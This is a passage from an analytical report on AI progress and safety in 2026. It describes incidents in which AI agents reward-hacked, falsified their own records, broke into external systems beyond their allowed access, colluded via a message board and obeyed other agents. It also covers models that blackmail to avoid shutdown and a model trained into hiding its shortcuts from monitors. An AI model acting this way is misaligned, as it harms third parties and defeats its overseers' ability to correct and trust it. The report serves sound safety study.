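The human judgments used as the standard are also not very reliable. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a reader of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

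Other tests with different standards show similar weaknesses. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models given ordinary instructions approved about 65 percent of the proposals that experts considered unsound. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a new paper and proposed cheap follow-up experiments. The larger models often made reasonable proposals but were worse at choosing among them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered the same topics and methods as the human papers but rarely took the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI gave the lowest marks to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that the unusual proposals were not good opportunities that people had overlooked.

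Chandra and colleagues describe something similar in physics. They find that agents asked for new problems dwell on details that don't interest people. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist switches to a simpler one that is just as interesting, but the agents seldom manage this. They present these observations as impressions they can't quantify, not as predictions.

### Why checkable answers matter

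Models do best where a program can check the answer, in large part because of how companies train them. In the later stages of training, companies reward successful attempts. A program can check a number or a Lean proof quickly and without human help, so the model can practice on an enormous scale. Checking a research proposal requires somebody to carry out the research, which can take months, and a poor result might mean the idea was bad or the researchers were unlucky. A company can use experts' ratings instead, but experts disagree, and the model may learn to write proposals that merely sound good.

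Work at Anthropic shows how much having a score to work toward matters, even within a single field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce faults such as deception in small models. The agents could test each method on a benchmark and use the score to try again. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Baig and colleagues' test, which appeared the same month, was also about AI safety, but its agents had no such score and did not do well.

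Benchmarks need tasks whose answers are easy to mark, and these tend to be the easiest tasks to train AI on. Benchmark scores can therefore rise steeply while AI improves much more slowly at work that is hard to mark, and forecasters who rely on benchmarks can easily miss the difference.

Slow progress on work that a program can't check would limit how much AI could speed up research as a whole. If a scientist spends 70 percent of her time on steps that a program can check, and AI makes those steps instant, she works about 3.3 times as fast, because the other 30 percent takes as long as before. That speedup would transform science, but it would not be runaway improvement.

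But AI research may be unusually easy to check. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text or how fast a program runs, so a company could use AI to find thousands of small gains without asking it for an original idea. Nobody knows how much progress that would produce. Jaffe and Sherburn note that progress on their tasks has come mostly from tuning and moderately difficult adaptation, and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

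### How each side reads the results

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the problem famous among people who worry about AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagined an AI that, when asked to prove the hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing hardware, a step the real proof did not require.

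A canary in a mine is a useful warning because the gas that kills it also kills miners. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a similar warning only if a system that can do such mathematics is also close to being able to do most other things. Williams points out that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Under Bayes' theorem, how much an AI result should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the result was if the forecast is true. Suppose two people start with a 20 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. One thinks AI was three times as likely to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 if superintelligence is that close as if it is not. That person's odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or a probability of about 43 percent. The other thinks mathematics is largely a separate skill, so the proof was only 1.2 times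 as likely. That person's probability should rise only to about 23 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how two people can accept every AI result and still disagree about whether superintelligence is near.

Kapoor and colleagues are closer to the second person, and the research-judgment tests give them some support. But a low score now is weak evidence about next year's score. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 99.9 percent within months.

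The unevenness of AI abilities is also less reassuring about danger than about how soon superintelligence will arrive. An AI system could be excellent at breaking into computers, as some already are, and poor at almost everything else. It would not be a superintelligence, but it could do great harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI, says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he calls that "a nightmare combination" at a time when companies are automating AI research.

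People who think superintelligence is distant should reconsider if reviewers start accepting the agents' work when Kapoor and colleagues repeat their test on unpublished papers. They should also reconsider if an agent chooses its own problem in physics and physicists find the answer important, or if models keep their lead over human experts when both must plan experiments without a score. People who think superintelligence is near should become less confident if several more generations of models answer nearly every checkable question correctly but still can't tell a good research proposal from a bad one.

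A sudden jump on Baig and colleagues' test would mean less than any of these, because a company could train a model on experts' ratings to predict their preferences without making it any better at research.

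## What misbehaviour by present AI systems shows

How AI systems have behaved so far is the best evidence of what they will do when they could gain by breaking the rules. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their own models did things nobody wanted. The most serious happened at OpenAI in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software in one specified way and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. It had left off many of the safeguards it puts on released models, to see what the models could do. Nearly all the misbehaviour came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a little came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already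 use.

Some of the tasks were impossible. On July 8 an agent stuck on one of them found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked the three researchers to investigate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

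Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The exchange on July 17 comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI responds to an outage that agents caused, and its repairs happen to wipe their message board |
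| July 8 | Testing resumes and agents set up a new board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

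The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that restrictions can deny defenders the tools they need.

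Between July 13 and 19, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though the company says this did not affect customers' data.

### What the agents were trying to do

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's first explanation, that the models were "hyperfocused" on the test and broke in to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instead looking for information about the automatic grader, so that they could fool it. Within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task without solving it, but they expected the grader to detect the cheating from the record of their work.

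Some agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications, which were apparently trial runs. None of this improved the agents' scores, because the grader OpenAI was actually using did not check how an agent had obtained its code.

OpenAI traces the behavior to four habits. The first is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common as it trained the research model, and that the training had rewarded them. The second is that the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The third is unauthorized communication, which OpenAI thinks grew out of legitimate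 training in teamwork.

The fourth was adopting goals from other agents. One agent wanted to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face but stopped, reasoning that its task did not permit harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead.

OpenAI had also made mistakes. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on this test. It estimates that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that attempts to compromise its infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is reassuring about the public product, but companies test their most capable models internally before outsiders can use them.

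The independent investigation has limits too. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. Agents running the same model had joined the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### Cheating or loss of control

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider this the first real loss of control. Whether it was depends on how strictly the term is defined. If it means that people can no longer stop a system, this did not qualify, since OpenAI was able to shut the tests down. But for eleven days after July 8, the ability to stop the agents was of little use, because nobody at OpenAI realized what was going on and the agents ran unchecked.

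Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagrees that anything ran amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view, the system cheated but did not go rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals.

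Woodward was speaking the day after OpenAI's first announcement, and later evidence weakens his claim that the agents misunderstood the request. OpenAI had told them to use only the specified method and had warned that other methods would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and then worked hard to get around it. Many also recognized that attacking another company was outside their task. Woodward's other claim, that they were cheating on a test and not rebelling, has held up well.

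A third group of critics blames OpenAI's engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit safety-critical systems, including ones for nuclear plants. She told Booth that the agents could reach a service for downloading software, so their environment had never been properly sealed. Nuclear operators often physically disconnect safety-critical systems from the internet. She is right that better isolation would probably have prevented the break-in, but it would not have changed what the agents tried to do. If a company expects its models to need the precautions used at nuclear plants, it already accepts much of the case for worrying about them.

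### Unwanted means and hostile aims

An AI system may do harm because the harm helps with its task (unwanted means) or because harm is its goal (hostile aims). Similarly, an accountant who falsifies figures to meet a sales target is dishonest but does not want to ruin the company, and would lose the motive if the target were removed. An accountant who does want to ruin the company would look for another way to do it.

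This difference is real, and OpenAI can use it. The company now rewards models for recognizing that a task is broken and stopping, which should help if impossible tasks were the cause. Some agents also showed scruples. One looked at the message board and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access. But such refusals were unusual. At the height of the attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

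The agents' only goal was a passing grade, but that does little to reassure researchers who worry about AI. A break-in does the same damage whatever the intruder was after. Hinton also argues that power helps with almost any goal, and to get their passing grade the agents collected passwords, recruited helpers and tampered with records. A system with the goal of taking over would begin in much the same way.

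Their motive also broadened. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered whatever might be useful to what they called the "swarm". Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the rest useful information. A machine fixated on its score would be unlikely to behave this way. The behaviour could be a side effect of training models to cooperate, but in that case training produced an aim that nobody chose.

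Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly in such a company within another six months. Those copies could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring while people handed more of the company's work to AI.

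Nobody can measure how close AI is to a takeover, so Cotra's percentage is more an expression of alarm than an estimate. The agents were also clumsy. They got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause, and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. But Cotra's more specific point is hard to dismiss. The agents were hiding from an automatic grader and made little effort to hide from people, but the records they learned to falsify are the same ones a human investigator would read.

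### How low the risk is, and why

OpenAI's case was the largest but not the only one. METR had documented 44 earlier incidents, at several companies, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access but had mistakenly connected it, so these incidents are weaker evidence about Claude's aims than the OpenAI case is about the aims of OpenAI's models.

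Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. In most of those records, the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone, so four in 481 million is not the probability that a model will misbehave when it can.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, partly because the models are not good at acting covertly, their known faults would do little harm, and a severe fault affecting all their behavior would probably have been discovered. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

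METR checked this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

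The review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. A reviewer in that position has more reason to soften criticism than praise, so the review's criticism deserves at least as much weight as its agreement.

The reason for judging the risk low matters more than the judgement itself, because it affects whether the risk will stay low as models improve. It could stay low if developers have learned to give models good aims. But if the risk is low because models cannot yet do catastrophic harm, each gain in ability reduces the safety margin.

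### Training a model to behave better

The best evidence that developers can improve a model's aims comes from research on an older failure. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that some would, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude did this and how to stop it.

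They concluded that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. That training gave it little guidance for acting by itself with software tools, so it relied on what it had absorbed from human writing, including science fiction in which AI systems turn against people. In one test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

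Researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
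| Examples of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In its training examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet the model behaved better when it faced a quite different dilemma itself. This training needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set in the row above, and the model also did best on a separate, broader audit of its behavior. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose back to 19 percent. The model seems to have learned more from good reasons than from good behavior alone.

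People who hope to align superintelligence would like to see models learn a principle in one setting and apply it in another. Nobody can rehearse every situation a superintelligent system might meet, and developers may not need to if models can generalise in this way.

In the same experiments, training on dilemmas much like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve the model's results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A low blackmail score was therefore not enough to show that the problem was solved.

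Jack Lindsey, a researcher on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over from one artificial test to another in older models, because Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out.

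In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models could tell they were in a test.

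### The treacherous turn

That disagreement is an early form of a problem Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI system has aims that people would not accept, and is clever enough to realize it. While it is weak, people can retrain it or shut it down, so its best course is to behave well. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it no longer has a reason to hide its aims, which have been the same all along. Bostrom called this change in behaviour the treacherous turn.

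If he is right, good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable. Suppose a tester puts the chance that a model has bad aims at 20 percent, and a model with good aims always passes the test. If a clumsy model with bad aims would pass only one time in ten, a pass should lower the tester's estimate to about 2 percent. If a cunning model with bad aims would always pass, the estimate should stay at 20 percent however many tests the model passes. Better test results might therefore not mean safer models.

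Someone can be pleased with today's models and still fear their successors. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) wrote that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

The theory can fit almost any result. If a model misbehaves, that shows it is misaligned, and if it behaves well, it may be biding its time. A claim that no observation could count against deserves suspicion. But Bostrom does predict that a capable system with bad aims would not show them early, whereas many people think it would.

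### Whether weaker systems fail first

Rohin Shah expected small failures to come before large ones because deception is difficult. To carry out a treacherous turn, a system has to understand that people would object to its aims, recognize when they are testing it, and keep its plans out of any reasoning they can read. It and every copy of it have to succeed at this every time. Systems will probably acquire these skills gradually and unevenly, so the first ones to attempt deception should be bad at it, and people will catch them while the stakes are still low.

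The agents at OpenAI plotted on a message board that kept a copy of nearly everything, so investigators could later read what they wrote. They also tried to deceive a grader before they were any good at it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If present models were already patient schemers, they would hardly have produced such a long record of crude misbehavior. The record is therefore evidence against the most frightening interpretation of today's systems, though it can't rule out a more careful model that nobody has caught.

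An early failure can serve as a warning only if someone notices it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. Anthropic didn't discover one of its four break-ins, which happened in January, until August. Both companies had the evidence in their records for weeks or months.

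The developers also have to correct the fault itself, and a mistake at Google shows how easily they can correct only its symptoms. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, describes a training run that penalized a model for taking shortcuts. By accident, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, which would look like success to anyone monitoring the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

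A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the training rewards both. The model can do either without having a plan or understanding that it is hiding anything. The failures-first argument rests on the assumption that a system must be clever before it can conceal its faults, but Google's accident suggests that developers can accidentally train a model to conceal its shortcuts. Google cites the accident to illustrate why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

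Google's other results were better. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behaviour, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

The record of early failures also depends on how well people can see what models are doing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Lindsey gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack. Cotra doubts that people will get another warning as clear as that attack.

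If models stop revealing their plans in words, researchers will have to look for those plans in the numbers that pass through the network. Lindsey's team has moved much of its effort to this in the past year. Such methods might distinguish a model with good aims from one that is only behaving well. No test of behavior can do this once a model is good enough at recognizing tests. The methods are still at an early stage, and nobody has shown that they would work on a system more capable than the people inspecting it.

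## How far ahead a sudden gain in ability could be seen

How much warning people get of a dangerous AI system depends largely on how abruptly AI's abilities grow. If the abilities grow steadily, people can measure the growth and estimate when systems will become dangerous. An abrupt gain could be complete before anyone outside the company responsible hears of it.

### How often technology has jumped

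A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for discontinuities in 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years early it came. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the new record came 95 years early.

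The researchers called a jump large if it equaled at least a century of progress at the previous rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record departed from it. Ten jumps were both large and robust, from an Egyptian pyramid of about 2650 BC to a superconductor in 1987.

The atomic bomb brought a sudden gain in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT, pound for pound, to twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump that AI Impacts equates to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) suggests several possible reasons for the jump: fission was a new source of energy, the US government spent enormous sums on it, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb with too little does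 not work at all.

Another was the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. John Alcock and Arthur Brown took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' plane could already do about 30 miles an hour, as fast as a record-breaking liner in 1909. But that plane could fly only a few hundred feet, and the gains in speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly the 1,600 miles across. The record then jumped because it reflected 16 years of those gains at once.

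Anyone who had tracked the range and speed of planes could have seen this coming. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile, which in 1957 cut the time needed to send a bomb from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and a rocket with that range had to be very fast.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. That share is far too high as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends in which somebody already suspected a jump. AI Impacts therefore calls its figure a loose upper bound.

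The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 12 of them had made a big jump. He then guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves 4 in 50, or about 10 percent after rounding. He put the chance of a jump in any given year at about 1 percent for a technology that jumps at all.

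The guess of a third has a little support, since AI Impacts had already studied eight of the same technologies and found clear jumps in three. But Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia entries and used his own judgment, and he admitted that someone interested in jumps might see too many. He had no systematic method for raising the estimate to 30 percent for AI, so that figure is best treated as one person's opinion.

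The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher fits to earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, the steamship that Butler mentioned in his letter, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a curve that assumes ships grew by a steady percentage each year, it came about 400 years early. But British warships had been growing at an ever faster rate, and measured against a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

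Some critics think the exercise is nearly useless, because with enough hindsight a researcher can find a smooth measure for almost anything. They give the example of shipbuilding, where progress did not look smooth from Japan under the shoguns. Japan had seen little of the intermediate steps when American steam warships arrived in 1853. Progress that is gradual to the people who measure it can therefore seem sudden to everyone else. This is a serious problem for AI because a few companies hold most of the measurements.

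Grace also noticed that jumps often coincide with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She had only looked quickly and wanted someone to check this. If she is right, people who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterward.

Progress in AI looked smooth in the two cases that AI Impacts checked. The best chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the present boom in neural networks, was also only a few years ahead of its trend.

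### Steady progress with sudden results

Even smooth progress can produce a sudden change in what an AI system can do. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it finishes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Reliability at each step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Length of task it finishes half the time |
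|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | About 7 steps |
| 99% | 61% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | About 693 steps |

If engineers halve the system's error rate per step every year, starting from 10 percent, its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.5 percent to 8 percent after one year, 28 percent after two and 53 percent after three. Someone who tested it only on the whole task would call it useless at the start and be surprised three years later. They could have predicted the result by measuring the error rate at each step, which fell steadily.

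Real tasks differ from this arithmetic because an agent can often notice a mistake and try again, and because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps at once. The arithmetic therefore shows the shape of the change better than its timing.

AI researchers have argued about a similar pattern since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, at which small models scored about as badly as guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. Nobody could have predicted those abilities from the smaller models' scores by extending the trend. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They pointed out that many of the tests gave no credit for nearly correct answers. When they scored arithmetic by how many digits were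 wrong, much of the suddenness disappeared and the models improved smoothly with size.

The reply is right about forecasting, since a finer measure can reveal progress that an all-or-nothing score hides. It is much less reassuring about danger, because gradual progress can still lead to a sudden ability to do harm. A burglar who has nine digits of a ten-digit code cannot open the safe, but he can once he has the tenth. Forecasting also remains difficult because it is far easier to find the right finer measure after an ability appears than before.

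### How fast AI is improving

Epoch's index of general ability merges scores from many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the trend and beat the previous record by five points. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later.

Epoch AI had earlier found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Those models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Grace had noticed the same combination in older technologies. The measures focused heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

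The most detailed evidence of a second change comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

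Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a rough estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

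METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is some of the best evidence so far that Good's feedback loop has started, although doubling the pace is far from runaway growth. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which AI does best.

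Some of the speed-up may have been a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This would make the lasting acceleration smaller but would not remove it.

OpenAI's figures appear to show a much sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

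The bend in OpenAI's curve might reflect delayed progress arriving together. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but anyone who argues for a lasting acceleration needs to show that theirs is the better explanation.

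A sevenfold change in loss does not mean that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast. Loss does not reflect the later stages of training, which can matter a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, the difference is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

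The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss broke its trend but the broader measures did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. METR had reviewed their note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

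Totals can also give a misleading impression of acceleration. The writer Benjamin Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company was growing any faster than before.

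### How far ahead of trend Claude Mythos was

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the clearest recent test of whether people can foresee a jump in ability. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations and launched Project Glasswing, a program worth more than $100 million, to secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

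In June, Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had found a great many but had also spent far more money looking.

The British government's AI Security Institute got a similar result. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model's results on short hacking puzzles continued the earlier improvement, while the improvement on simulated attacks with many steps was significant. This fits the arithmetic of the 50-step task, because a modest gain in reliability makes little difference to a short puzzle but a large difference to a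 long attack.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model fit the existing trend once its size is taken into account. The change, he says, was that Anthropic could make models bigger again. If he is right, someone who knew the model's size while it was being trained could have roughly predicted its abilities, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew it.

AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress, so a seven-month jump would not count as even a small one. That threshold suits ships and bridges, but ten years of progress at AI's recent rate would be 140 points on Epoch's index. AI could become far more dangerous than it is now without ever making a jump that large. For AI, then, a direct estimate of how much time is left is more useful than the history of discontinuities.

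### Working out the warning time

A rough estimate needs three quantities:

warning time = (remaining gap ÷ rate of progress) − delay

The gap is the distance between the best model that outsiders know about and the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous. The delay is how long the developer had that model before outsiders learned what it could do. The delay matters because the developer has been improving on the model in the meantime.

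In one example of the delay, Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. There, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

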